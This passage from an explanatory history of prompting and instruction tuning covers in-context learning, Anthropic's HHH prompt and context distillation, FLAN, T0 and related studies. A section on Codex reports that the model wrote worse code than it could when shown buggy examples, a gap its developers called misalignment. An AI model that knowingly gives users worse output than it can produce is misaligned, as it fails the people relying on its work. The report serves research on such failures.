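Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, set out the mathematics behind this claim. Suppose that a small model predicts y as W × x. With N examples and a step size η, one step of gradient descent changes W by

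ΔW = −(η/N) × Σᵢ (W xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀ

The examples (1, 2) and (2, 4) follow the rule "double the number". If W starts at 0 and η = 0.2, the errors are −2 and −4, so the step raises W by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The prediction for a new input of 3 moves from 0 to 3, halfway to the right answer of 6.

A simplified attention layer can produce the same change. Multiplying ΔW by a new input x gives a sum of the examples' errors, each weighted in proportion to the similarity between xᵢ and x. Attention also weights earlier items by similarity. Earlier researchers had used this correspondence to set a transformer's weights by hand so that reading the examples had exactly the effect of one training step.

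Shen and colleagues object that such a construction shows only that a transformer could work this way, which doesn't establish that pretrained language models do. The networks in the supporting experiments were trained on the same kind of task they were tested on, such as long runs of linear regression problems, whereas GPT-3 was trained on ordinary text. The hand-chosen weights are also unrealistic. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, more than 99.99% of the entries in two of the main weight tables would have to be zero, but the real model has far fewer values near zero. One part of the construction also depends on the number of examples, which can change from prompt to prompt while the model's weights stay fixed.

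Shen and colleagues' other main argument is about the order of the examples. Reordering the examples in a prompt can change the answer a great deal, but it makes no difference to plain gradient descent, which averages over all of them. Prompting therefore can't be exactly equivalent to plain gradient descent, though it could still roughly resemble it or match a method that takes the examples one at a time. But in tests on LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning on the examples also changed the model's output probabilities differently from putting them in the prompt. Shen and colleagues consider the equivalence unproven. For models pretrained on ordinary text, function vectors currently have much better experimental support.

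### Consequences for writing prompts

Researchers still can't trace everything a large model does with its examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that even copying repeated sequences becomes more complex in larger networks. The practical lessons come mainly from the experiments with labels. Most of those experiments used models from 2020 to 2023, so the direction of the effects is a better guide than the exact numbers.

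Examples reliably show a model the form of the answer, the allowed labels and which familiar task to perform. They should look like the real inputs and include every label. An occasional wrong label often does little harm, although correct labels gave the best results overall.

A new rule is harder to convey through examples, particularly when it conflicts with what the words usually mean. Suppose a help desk wants to label a message "urgent" only if a customer has lost data, however angry the message sounds. A model may recognise the familiar task of spotting urgent messages and apply the ordinary meaning of "urgent", even if every example follows the desk's rule. Neutral labels such as "A" and "B" remove the conflict, but they also remove a useful clue to the task and work well only with a capable model and enough examples. Stating the rule in words alongside the examples is a sensible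 precaution.

The help desk should test its prompt on messages where its own rule and the ordinary meaning give different labels, such as a furious complaint about an invoice or a polite note about missing files. On most other messages the two give the same label, so a model that has not learned the rule could still get a high overall score.

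## Prompting a pretrained model to act as an assistant, 2020 to 2021

The GPT-3 experiments only partly answered whether a pretrained model would act on a rule stated in words, because their zero-shot prompts were mostly short cues for familiar tasks. In 2020 and 2021, researchers tried two ways of getting more general help from a pretrained model by prompting alone. They gave it the instructions a person would get, or they showed it a long transcript of an assistant behaving well and let it continue.

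### Bare instructions

Efrat and Levy (2020), in *The Turking Test*, gave GPT-2 the kind of instructions given to "turkers", who do small paid jobs on the website Amazon Mechanical Turk. Three of the tasks were jobs that turkers had done to build well-known datasets. For SNLI, a natural language inference dataset, workers read a photo's caption and wrote one sentence about the photo that was true, one that might be true and one that was false. For SQuAD, they wrote questions about a Wikipedia paragraph, and for NewsQA, about the highlights of a news story. The other tasks were much simpler, such as writing the fourth word of a sentence.

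Efrat and Levy scored GPT-2 leniently. They reworded each instruction until they found a version that suited the model, and reported the better result from two methods of picking tokens. They accepted an introduction before the answer and ignored irrelevant text after it, since GPT-2 rarely stopped by itself. For SQuAD, they accepted three questions without answers, although the original instructions encouraged workers to write five and mark the answers.

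| Instruction | Correct outputs | Always giving the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Write three sentences about a caption (SNLI) | 0.4% | – |
| Write questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) | 0.2% | – |
| Write questions about news highlights (NewsQA) | 4.2% | – |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% | – |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as being plural | 3.5% | – |
| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% | 6.4% ("the") |
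| Write the nth character of a sentence | 1.3% | 13.8% ("e") |

Most of the mistakes are to be expected from a program that continues text. In 24% of the NewsQA outputs, GPT-2 continued the news story, for instance by adding more highlights. In 19% of the SNLI outputs, it wrote further instructions. When instructed to give the nth word, it repeated the sentence or the whole instruction 46% of the time. It also reused details from the example in the instructions. The NewsQA example was about the politician Sarah Palin, and after highlights about an auctioned rhinestone glove, GPT-2 generated the question "Does this item fit with Palin's personality?"

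Efrat and Levy nevertheless argued that instructions are a better way to specify tasks than examples. An instruction can include examples, and it can also state what not to do. For instance, the NewsQA instructions forbid questions that begin with "why". If a set of examples simply contained no such questions, a reader couldn't tell whether they were forbidden or absent by chance. The argument is sound, but GPT-2 couldn't use this advantage. On NewsQA, 49% of its outputs contained a "why" question or a forbidden kind of "how" question.

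*The Turking Test* reports results from a model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's weights, because its researchers had applied for access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and were still waiting when they wrote the paper. They thought a larger model, or one trained on instructions, might do better. A later experiment suggests that size alone was not enough. In *Instruction Induction* (2022), models saw a few solved examples and had to write the instruction behind them. The researchers scored each instruction by having another model carry it out. GPT-3 reached only 9.8% of human performance. It often failed by continuing the prompt's story about a friend, with phrases like "The friend's output was:", instead of writing an instruction. The largest InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, reached 65.7%. Writing an instruction is a different skill from following one, so these results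 don't show how GPT-3 would have done on the Turking Test.

### Fourteen invented conversations

Pretrained models continue text, which is less of a limitation when the text is a conversation with a good assistant. If the transcript ends with a new request, a helpful reply is a likely continuation. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team used such transcripts to turn Anthropic's pretrained models into general assistants. Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in line with what people want or value, and the team defined an aligned system as one that is helpful, honest and harmless.

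Their 4,600-word prompt consists of 14 invented conversations. Two members of the team wrote it informally, before the team had built any tests to tune it on. The GitHub user jareddk published the text as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. The prompt begins by describing an AI that tries to be "helpful, polite, honest, sophisticated, emotionally aware, and humble-but-knowledgeable". In the conversations, people ask about salting pasta water, nested Python dictionaries, a friend's parenting and a hand that has tingled for three weeks. The assistant asks what they mean, says when it is unsure and revises its drafts on request, but it never has to refuse a dangerous request.

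A program adds the user's message to the end of the prompt in the same layout, and the model writes the assistant's turn. The program stops the model when it produces the label that opens the user's next turn, which marks the end of the assistant's reply.

The example conversations in an assistant prompt share only the assistant's manner, whereas GPT-3's few-shot prompts contained many examples of one task. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a pretrained model with such a prompt a "rudimentary" assistant. The model still only predicts text, and the prompt makes helpful replies the most probable continuation. In 2022, OpenAI similarly used GPT-3 with a few-shot prefix as a baseline for InstructGPT.

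### Larger models gained more from the prompt

Askell and colleagues tested models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. For their main test they wrote about 200 requests, each with a better and a worse reply, and checked which reply the model favoured. They scored a reply a to a request q by

log [P(a | q) / P(a)]

which corrects for common wording in the same way as the GPT-3 team's division by a neutral cue. The prompt raised accuracy, and larger models gained more. They also improved on the questions about harm, even though the prompt never shows the assistant turning down a harmful request. The team took this as a sign that larger models are better at recognising what kind of character the conversations imply.

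A test of offensive language gave a similar result but is harder to interpret. Without the prompt, larger models wrote more toxic continuations of sentences taken from the web. Toxicity was lower with the prompt, and for sentences that were already toxic, the reduction grew with model size. But the prompted models were also explicitly asked to complete the sentence in a non-toxic way, while the unprompted ones received only the sentence, so some of the improvement may come from that request rather than from the 14 conversations.

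The team also had crowd workers chat with pairs of models and choose the more helpful and honest reply, about 6,000 times in all. Workers preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to the 200-million-parameter one 84% of the time, but preferred it to the 13-billion-parameter one only 55% of the time. Askell and colleagues suspected that hurried workers couldn't tell the two largest models apart.

A short prompt with only one conversation did surprisingly well. The judges preferred its replies to the full prompt's in 44% of comparisons on the 13-billion-weight model and 47% on the largest, so the other 13 conversations improved replies only a little by their judgment. The team left out models with no prompt because they would probably not have kept to the format of a conversation, so the comparison doesn't measure how much the first conversation helped.

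An "alignment tax" is a loss of ability caused by making a model better behaved. The small models showed one on two sets of short programming problems, where they solved fewer problems with the prompt than without it. The models with 13 and 52 billion weights solved more with it. Askell and colleagues suggest that the prompt confuses small models. That seems plausible, since thousands of words about pasta and parenting are mostly irrelevant to a coding problem, and a small model may be less able to ignore them.

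Another possible cause of the large models' gain is that, in the coding test, the team had the assistant say it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Code that follows such a statement is probably better than average, and a model that uses context well could pick up on that without any of the 14 conversations. On LAMBADA, the test of guessing a passage's last word, the prompt slightly lowered scores at all model sizes, although changing the layout of the passages had a far larger effect.

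The prompt also used most of the models' context window of 8,192 tokens, leaving about 1,500. At the prompt's own ratio of tokens to words, that is roughly 1,000 words for the user's messages and the assistant's replies together. GPT-3's window was a quarter as large, too small to hold the prompt.

### Context distillation

Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would free this space, but it has a different effect from prompting. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to produce the prompt's text, while prompting makes it predict what follows that text. Askell and colleagues illustrate the difference with the numbers from 1 to 63. A model that has them in its prompt gives 64 a probability close to 1 as the next number. A model fine-tuned on them doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, although it quickly continues the sequence once someone begins counting.

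What the team wanted was a model that behaves as if the conversations were always there. Their method, context distillation, trains a model without the prompt to give the predictions that the original model gives with it:

L(θ) = D_KL( p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X) )

C is the prompt and X is other text. p₀ stands for the original model and p_θ for the model in training, which sees only X. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. For a single next token it is

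Σᵥ p₀(v | C, text so far) × log [ p₀(v | C, text so far) / p_θ(v | text so far) ]

where v runs over the vocabulary. The sum is zero if the two models agree and grows as they move apart.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user asks a vague question. With the prompt, the original model assigns a probability of 0.6 to a token that begins a clarifying question and 0.4 to all other tokens. Without the prompt, it assigns 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence at the start of training is 0.6 × log(0.6/0.1) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.9) = 0.75, using natural logarithms. When training has moved the new model's probabilities to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.02. The new model now asks for clarification about half the time without the prompt.

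In practice, the team went through these steps:

1. They placed the prompt, and the label that opens a new conversation, before a passage of other text. Half of the passages came from general pretraining data and half from Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer website.
2. They ran the 52-billion-weight model on the result and stored its 50 most probable tokens at each position, with their probabilities. All other tokens went into a single remaining category.
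3. They removed the prompt and trained models of every size to match the stored probabilities.

The smaller models therefore learned from the largest model's predictions rather than their own. For them, the method combined absorbing a prompt with imitating a stronger model.

On many of the team's tests, distilled models did about as well as prompted ones. Crowd workers preferred the prompted versions about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence that distillation made the responses worse. Distillation worked better than fine-tuning on the 14 conversations, but most of that advantage disappeared when the team put a couple of conversations back into the prompt after training.

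Context distillation, like prompting, does not require anyone to write thousands of example answers, because the prompt specifies the behaviour and the model produces its own training targets. But it is a form of training, since it changes the model's weights and a developer has to repeat it after every edit to the prompt. The new model is also unlikely to behave better than the prompted model it copies.

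Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, applied the method to a wider range of prompts. In one experiment, the teacher and student began as the same model, which the team had already trained on other written instructions. The teacher saw a task description with two good and two bad examples, while the student saw only the input. The student initially scored 9.0 on word overlap with reference answers because it had no way of knowing what the task was. Distillation raised its score to 34.7, compared with 43.4 for the teacher, and the student used 11 times fewer tokens than the teacher.

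They also distilled examples into the model's weights. Distilling eight examples of turning questions into database queries worked 9% better than ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. By distilling several prompts at once, the team could use more examples than fit in the context window.

*On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models* (2026) refines the method by having the student generate its own responses without the prompt. Training then compares the student's probabilities on those responses with the teacher's, which corrects the mistakes the student makes. The method also uses the reverse KL divergence, which penalises the student most for favouring tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability.

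### Copying the quality of the prompt

A prompt full of good answers makes good answers more probable, so a prompt full of mistakes should make mistakes more probable, even when the model could do better. OpenAI tested this on Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021).

The test used 158 short Python problems. For 30 of them, the Codex team wrote solutions with subtle bugs, such as counting one step too few or mistyping a single character. Programs with such bugs often run without an error message but give a wrong answer. The team gave Codex each problem either alone or after three other problems, whose solutions were all correct or all buggy. In some prompts, they added a comment telling the model to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs.

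Codex wrote worse code when its prompt contained examples with subtle bugs than when the examples were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Adding a comment that asked for correct code helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones, so a user who simply stated the problem wasn't getting the best code it could write.

Bugs in a user's existing code could have the same effect, and users with buggy code are often the ones who most need help. The Codex team called this a failure of alignment rather than skill. They defined a model as misaligned if it can produce the output a user would prefer, and can tell that the user would prefer it, but gives a different one. Codex's results after correct examples are good evidence that it could write better code. The evidence that it could tell what the user wanted is weaker, because the team assumed they could easily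 fine-tune Codex to detect the comment asking for correct code but didn't report trying it.

They also considered whether the buggy code was so unusual that it made the model perform worse. They thought this unlikely, because the training data came from GitHub, which contains plenty of poor code, and they had chosen common kinds of bugs.

The recognition theory of in-context learning offers a simple explanation. A file whose first three functions contain mistakes probably comes from a careless programmer, so its fourth function probably has mistakes too. A model trained to predict code should therefore lower its estimate of the programmer's skill. Larger models might do this more readily, just as they were better at following flipped labels. But some of the growth in the gap could arise because small models solve few problems with any prompt, so a bad prompt can't lower their scores much.

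Good examples are also harder to write than they look. In one conversation in Anthropic's prompt, the assistant teaches a beginner about loops using a line of Python that starts with a capitalized "For", which is a syntax error. In another, a user says that Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the US constitution, and the assistant doesn't correct the error. Nobody measured whether these mistakes affected the models, but they are as much a part of the pattern the model continues as the assistant's politeness is.

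Later, *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) placed the bug in the program that the model has to finish. The researchers reversed an operator in the first part of a correct solution, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and kept the cases in which the altered program failed its tests. The models did poorly on the resulting 1,896 unfinished programs. This problem differs somewhat from the Codex one, because a model that ignores the bug will fail even if the code it adds would have been right in the original program.

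Bug-free code in the prompt doesn't guarantee bug-free output either. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025) collected real Java programs in which developers had made and later fixed a mistake. They gave seven models only the code before the faulty line and had them write the next line. On average, 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, and for GPT-4o, 83% were. The models had probably learned those lines in training. A prompt can steer a model towards better or worse parts of what it has learned, but it doesn't remove the mistakes the model has learned.

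### Reasons to expect more from training

Askell and colleagues found prompting more effective than they expected but did not think it would be enough. They worried that a prompt can only get a model to imitate some mixture of the texts it was trained on, so the model might never do better than those texts.

They gave honesty as an example. They wanted a model to be honest about its own abilities, but a model that imitates an honest-sounding person may still imply that it can book a flight. In the prompt, when asked about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996, the assistant replies that its memory is "a bit hazy" and suggests looking it up. Two people invented that reply, so it doesn't reflect what any of the models knew. A model that copies it may sound unsure about facts it knows well, or confident about others that it has made up. To teach a model when to be unsure, someone has to check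 the model's own answers, which a fixed set of conversations can't do.

The team also noted that future models might go through several kinds of training, including reinforcement learning, and that prompts might work differently afterward.

However, the team also found that prompting can beat fine-tuning when there is very little data. A model fine-tuned on only fourteen conversations may learn their particular content instead of the general behaviour. In a prompt, the same conversations only narrow down what kind of text is likely to follow. The evidence comes mainly from one set of conversations and the team's own tests, and it gives little indication of what happens when a developer has thousands of examples. Adding two conversations after fine-tuning also improved the fine-tuned model's results.

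The Codex team's proposed remedies were nearly all forms of training. Developers could remove buggy code from the pretraining data, or label the data by quality and then ask for "high quality" code when using the model. They could fine-tune on good code, though they might need automatic checks to select it because people find it hard to write code without bugs. They could also have people judge whether the model's programs were correct and helpful, and train it to produce programs that people rate more highly.

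## Training on public datasets rewritten as instructions, 2021 to 2022

After GPT-2 failed the Turking Test, Efrat and Levy suggested that a model trained on instructions might do better. From 2021, several research groups tried this using existing public datasets of labelled data built for fine-tuning. They added a plain-language description of the task to each input and fine-tuned a single model on all the datasets together. This is called instruction tuning.

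To produce an answer y, an instruction-tuned model M uses I_t, the instruction for task t, as well as the input x:

y = M(I_t, x)

The researchers then test the model on held-out tasks, which were absent from its training. For example, they might train it on translation, summarising and judging film reviews, then test it on natural language inference.

### Instructions written for crowdworkers

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions* (2021), Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues collected the instructions that researchers had given to paid workers when building nine datasets. These were often long, so the team split them into small tasks. For instance, workers on one set of science questions had combined two facts, written a question and its answer, and made up wrong answers. Each of these steps became a task. The collection, Natural Instructions, has 61 tasks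 and 193,000 instances (inputs with their correct outputs). Every instruction has the same layout, including a definition of the task, things to avoid, and examples of good and bad answers. People who followed the instructions got over 96% of a sample right.

The team fine-tuned BART, a pretrained model with 140 million weights, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12. Its ROUGE-L overlap score was 32 with instructions and 13 without them. The paper reports this as a 19% gain, meaning 19 ROUGE-L points. The comparison favors the instructions, because without them the model gets only an input and nothing that identifies the task. With only a one-sentence command, BART scored 20, so the rest of the instructions added 12 points. Adding the definition to the command raised the classification score from 7 to 50, and adding good examples raised the score for writing questions from 27 to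 53.

Training BART on more tasks improved its results on new tasks, but only when it received instructions. It still scored far below separate copies of BART fine-tuned on each test task, which averaged 66.

GPT-3 scored only 24 with the same full instructions, although it is more than a thousand times as large as BART. But when Mishra and colleagues removed the examples of bad answers, GPT-3's score rose to 44 and BART's to 35. GPT-3 may have copied the bad examples, much as Codex copied bugs. The team also limited GPT-3's answers to 16 tokens and used a version whose name, "davinci-instruct", suggests that OpenAI had already trained it on instructions. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that instruction tuning can make up for a thousandfold difference in size.

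### FLAN's training data

Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google (2021) applied the idea to a much larger model in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*. They started from LaMDA-PT, a pretrained model with 137 billion weights, and named the instruction-tuned version FLAN. They sorted 62 public datasets into 12 clusters by kind of task, such as translation, summarising and natural language inference. For each dataset they wrote ten templates, which are instructions with gaps for the contents of a row. Up to three of the ten reversed the task, for instance by asking for a film review instead of asking whether a given review was positive.

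The following row is the first in the training set of RTE, an inference dataset. One of FLAN's templates turns it into a training example like this:

```
Row in the dataset
  premise:     No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet.
  hypothesis:  Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq.
  label:       not entailment

Text given to the model
  No weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq yet.
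  Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that
  "Weapons of mass destruction found in Iraq."?
  OPTIONS:
  - yes
  - no

Correct answer
  no
```

The list of options tells the model which answers count, to avoid the competition between wordings that affected GPT-3's multiple-choice scores.

The training program drew rows at random from all the datasets and picked a random template for each. Some datasets were far larger than others, so the team limited their influence. If dataset d has n_d rows, its share of the training examples is

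min(n_d, 3000) / Σⱼ min(nⱼ, 3000)

A dataset with 30,000 rows, the most the team took from any dataset, therefore supplied 15 times as many training examples as one with 200 rows, rather than 150 times. The training took about 60 hours on 128 cores of Google's machine-learning processors and used less than 2% as many steps as pretraining.

Some earlier researchers had called a task new if the model hadn't trained on the same dataset, so a model could be trained on one inference dataset and tested on another. Wei and colleagues held out whole clusters instead. To test inference, they trained a version of FLAN without the seven inference datasets, and also left out paraphrase detection because it is so similar. They trained a separate version for each cluster they tested, so FLAN's published scores come from several models with different training data.

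### FLAN's results with and without examples

Zero-shot FLAN beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets and few-shot GPT-3 on 10. For these counts, the team used the template that did best on labelled development data, typically 200 rows. Perez, Kiela and Cho had criticised this practice.

GPT-3 also differed from FLAN in its pretraining data, so LaMDA-PT, the model FLAN was built from, is a better comparison. The table gives FLAN's average score over all templates. LaMDA-PT's prompts contained 5 examples for most of these tasks and 10 for TriviaQA.

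| Task | LaMDA-PT, no examples | LaMDA-PT, examples | FLAN, no examples | FLAN, examples | GPT-3, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French to English (BLEU) | 7.2 | 34.7 | 35.5 | 38.0 | 39.2 |
| English to Romanian (BLEU) | 3.5 | 22.9 | 16.7 | 20.5 | 21.0 |
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 51.0 | 92.3 | 92.6 | 94.4 | 95.6 |
| Factual questions (TriviaQA) | 18.4 | 55.1 | 55.0 | 57.2 | – |
| Inference (ANLI, round 2) | 39.9 | 37.5 | 43.9 | 41.6 | 34.0 |

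On French translation, film reviews and TriviaQA, FLAN without examples in the prompt did about as well as LaMDA-PT with a handful of them, so instruction tuning seems to have helped about as much as the examples did. It helped less than examples on translation into Romanian. On ANLI, where examples helped neither LaMDA-PT nor GPT-3, instruction tuning improved results slightly.

LaMDA-PT's scores come from prompts designed for GPT-3, because the model could do almost nothing with FLAN's instructions. When asked to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". FLAN handled such requests but still failed at some easy ones. It couldn't return the second word of a sentence, a task much like one in the Turking Test, and when asked to answer a question in Danish, it translated the question instead.

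Instruction tuning also helped little on tasks that already consist of continuing a text. FLAN beat LaMDA-PT on only three of seven tests of common sense and of working out what a word refers to. In many of these tests, the model chooses the ending that best completes a sentence or story. Pretraining already gives it direct practice at this, and an instruction adds almost no information.

### The stated motive

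Wei and colleagues began by observing that GPT-3 did much worse without examples than with them. They wrote that better zero-shot performance would expand large language models' "reach to a broader audience". In an appendix, they said they hoped models trained on instructions would be "more accessible to non-technical users".

The burden of supplying examples was only part of the motive for instruction tuning. "Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners" mainly describes a problem of skill, since GPT-3's users had to write prompts that looked like its training text, such as an imitation exam with an answer key. The paper also notes that instruction-tuned models might need less data and expertise to use, but it does not estimate the work of collecting examples, searching for a good set or processing them with every question. It does mention the cost of serving a model as large as FLAN.

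With models trained this way, a short instruction can often replace the examples in a prompt, but the training itself still uses labelled data. FLAN was trained on dozens of labelled datasets so that each user would need fewer examples later.

### What FLAN's improvement depended on

To see whether the variety of tasks mattered, the team held out three clusters and trained models on between one and seven of the others. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with every added cluster except sentiment analysis, and was still rising at seven. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. Using more templates per dataset made very little difference, which surprised the team, since they had written ten for each to keep the model from depending on one wording.

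To test whether training on many tasks would have been enough without instructions, the team changed the text that accompanied each input and averaged the results over four held-out task clusters.

| Text with each training input | Text with each test input | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Instruction | 55.2 |
| None | Instruction | 37.3 |
| Name of the task and dataset | Instruction | 46.6 |
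| Name of the task and dataset | Name of the task and dataset | 47.0 |

The model trained without any added text had no instructions in its training data, so part of its low score may come from the unfamiliar test format. The last row is a fairer comparison because the training and test formats match, and the score is still 8 points below FLAN's. On inference alone, the model trained and tested with names scored 60.2 to FLAN's 56.2, but that result depends heavily on one dataset with only 56 test questions.

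In this family of models, instruction tuning improved performance on held-out tasks for models with 68 and 137 billion weights, but made it worse for those with 8 billion or fewer. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning the roughly 40 training tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Instruction tuning doesn't harm all small models, however, since it had helped BART, which has far fewer than 8 billion weights.

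Finally, the FLAN team added up to 16 solved examples to the instructions in both training and testing. Average scores improved in every task cluster, most on tasks whose answers are long or can take many forms. On WebNLG, where the model turns structured data into sentences, the overlap score rose from 50.6 to 68.5. Scores also depended less on the choice of template when the prompt contained examples. However, adding examples lowered scores on all three rounds of ANLI.

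### Larger and more varied collections

T0, the model that the low-compute method T-Few fine-tunes, appeared shortly after FLAN. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021) tried to get similar results from a smaller model with more varied prompts. They recruited 36 contributors from 24 institutions to write the prompts and encouraged them to be creative. In one template, the user is an administrator of the question website Quora who wants to know whether two posts are duplicates that can be merged.

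T0, which has 11 billion weights, matched or beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 9 of 11 held-out datasets. Sanh and colleagues reported the median score over all their prompts for each dataset instead of selecting the best prompt, so this result is closer to what a user could expect than FLAN's 20 out of 25. They also tested a single model on all four held-out kinds of task. The separation between training and test tasks was looser in one respect, because T0 was trained on paraphrase detection before it was tested on natural language inference.

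A version of T0 with 3 billion weights also improved, which conflicts with FLAN's results for small models. Sanh and colleagues suggested this might be because T0 is based on Google's T5, which, like BERT, first learned to recover hidden text, or because T0's prompts were more varied than FLAN's. They did not test which of these mattered. Increasing the number of prompts per dataset from one to an average of 5.7 improved the median score on 8 of the 11 datasets and narrowed the spread of scores between prompts on 7.

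T0's results on HellaSwag, where the model chooses how a text continues, provided more evidence that instructions add little to sentence completion. Removing the instructions from the test prompts raised T0's median accuracy from 33.7% to 57.9%.

*Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) expanded the earlier Natural Instructions collection to 1,616 tasks of 76 types, contributed by 88 people. The task definitions average 57 words, compared with 8 for FLAN's. Tk-Instruct, an 11-billion-weight model trained on the collection, scored 62.0 on 119 held-out English tasks, while OpenAI's InstructGPT, with 175 billion weights, scored 52.1. Every prompt contained two solved examples as well as the definition, so this was not a zero-shot test. Tk-Instruct had the advantage of having been trained on prompts in exactly this layout.

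The collection was large enough to compare the effect of adding tasks with the effect of adding examples per task. Scores rose by a roughly equal amount each time the team doubled the number of tasks, up to all 757 English training tasks, but using more than 64 examples per task brought almost no further improvement. A model with 770 million weights trained on all 757 tasks did about as well as one with 3 billion weights trained on 128 tasks. A developer with a fixed budget therefore gains more from adding a new kind of task than from adding examples of an old one.

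Google trained Flan-PaLM on 1,836 tasks, including some whose answers contain written reasoning steps. According to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024), its 540-billion-weight version outperformed the original PaLM by 9.4% on average.

### Learning instructions or learning answer formats

A model can improve on these tests without getting better at following instructions. If training teaches it to answer an inference question with "yes" or "no" instead of rambling, its score will go up even if it ignores the question's wording.

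Webson and Pavlick (2021) tested this in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?* by giving models bad instructions. They wrote more than 30 templates for inference problems. Some described the task properly, some asked for a different task, and others contained irrelevant remarks. Webson had also helped lead the T0 project. The table shows three results on RTE, without examples, for T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets.

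| Text between the premise and the hypothesis | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| "Are we justified in saying" | 78% |
| "Is that grammatically correct?" | 78% |
| A remark welcoming the loss of most inflections in Middle English | 72% |

All the sentences in RTE are grammatical, so a model that judged grammar would have scored only 52.7%. Webson and Pavlick also doubted that a person could score 72% after reading a remark about Middle English.

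Across all templates, T0++ did significantly better with proper instructions than with any other kind. The 11-billion-parameter T0, trained on fewer datasets, did no better with proper instructions than with mildly misleading ones, such as a question about whether the hypothesis paraphrases the premise. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did about as well with mildly or extremely misleading instructions as with proper ones. Sensitivity to the meaning of an instruction therefore seems to grow with model size and the number of training datasets, although three models are too few to establish a trend.

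Webson and Pavlick rejected the explanation that the models were simply ignoring the text between the two sentences, because removing it altogether made the results much worse. The test is narrow, however. A pair of sentences and a choice between "yes" and "no" suggest a question about whether one sentence follows from the other, so a model might work out the task without a usable instruction. A model given only an English sentence could not work out that the user wants it translated into Romanian.

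Developers did want some insensitivity to wording. When Sanh and colleagues ran the original GPT-3 on RTE with ten sensible prompts, nine gave results close to guessing. T0's results varied much less across prompts, but its answers also stayed steady when a prompt should have changed them.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, trained a 770-million-parameter Tk-Instruct on task definitions with nearly everything removed. For classification tasks they kept only the list of labels, and for tasks with free-form answers they deleted the whole definition. These models scored almost as well as models trained on the full definitions. Training with solved examples that had wrong answers also worked nearly as well as training with correct ones, as long as there were no more than 50 training rows per task.

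Their most damaging comparison is with random guessing among the permitted labels, which got 42.6% of the classification questions right. Before instruction tuning, the model got 12.8% right, and only 27% of its answers were permitted labels. Training on one example per task raised the share of answers that were permitted labels to 97% and accuracy to 43%. Learning to answer with a permitted label could account for all of this gain.

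With 200 rows per task, accuracy rose to 52%, higher than random guessing would achieve. T0's results on the same tasks also suggest that instruction tuning teaches more than format. T0 scored 34.0%, below random guessing, because over a third of its answers were not permitted labels. When Kung and Peng restricted it to the permitted labels, its accuracy rose to 51.3%. T0 had learned a different answer format, so its original score understated its ability on the tasks.

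The stripped definitions are weaker evidence than they first appear, because the prompts still contained two solved examples. These show the model what to do, which leaves less for a definition to add. Results from Wang and colleagues for a 3-billion-weight model make it possible to separate the two:

| Task information in the prompt, in training and test | Score |
|---|---|
| Short task name | 21.2 |
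| Definition | 45.0 |
| Two examples | 49.3 |
| Definition and two examples | 54.3 |

Giving the model a definition instead of only a name raises its score by 24 points when there are no examples, but by only 5 points when there are two. The larger gain shows that the model uses at least some of the definition's content.

Kung and Peng also reported some evidence against their own objection. They tested Alpaca, a 7-billion-weight model trained on 52,000 varied instructions, with full and stripped definitions. With the stripped definitions, its score fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on tasks with free-form answers, but only from 45.1 to 41.7 on classification. They tested no larger model, while the FLAN experiment in which instructions beat dataset names by 8 points used a model with 137 billion weights.

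The objection is therefore strongest for small models on classification tests, where giving a valid label already earns much of the score, and much weaker for free-form answers. This is a problem for training on public datasets, since so many of them have labels or short phrases as answers. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that even their large collection was skewed towards short responses. Developers later turned to other sources of instruction data, which Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Alignment-Centric Paradigm*, group into answers from people, answers from stronger models, and material that a model generates and improves itself. Most requests that people type into language models are not benchmark tasks, and in 2022 OpenAI compared models trained on the FLAN and T0 data with its own on requests from its customers.

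## InstructGPT in 2022: training on people's requests and preferences

OpenAI gave some customers an early instruction-trained GPT-3 in January 2021, months before FLAN and T0 appeared, and described the full method a year later. The resulting models are called InstructGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call GPT-3's pretraining objective misaligned because it trained the model to predict the next token of a web page, whereas users wanted it to "follow the user's instructions helpfully and safely". They add that making a model larger doesn't by itself make it better at doing what users want.

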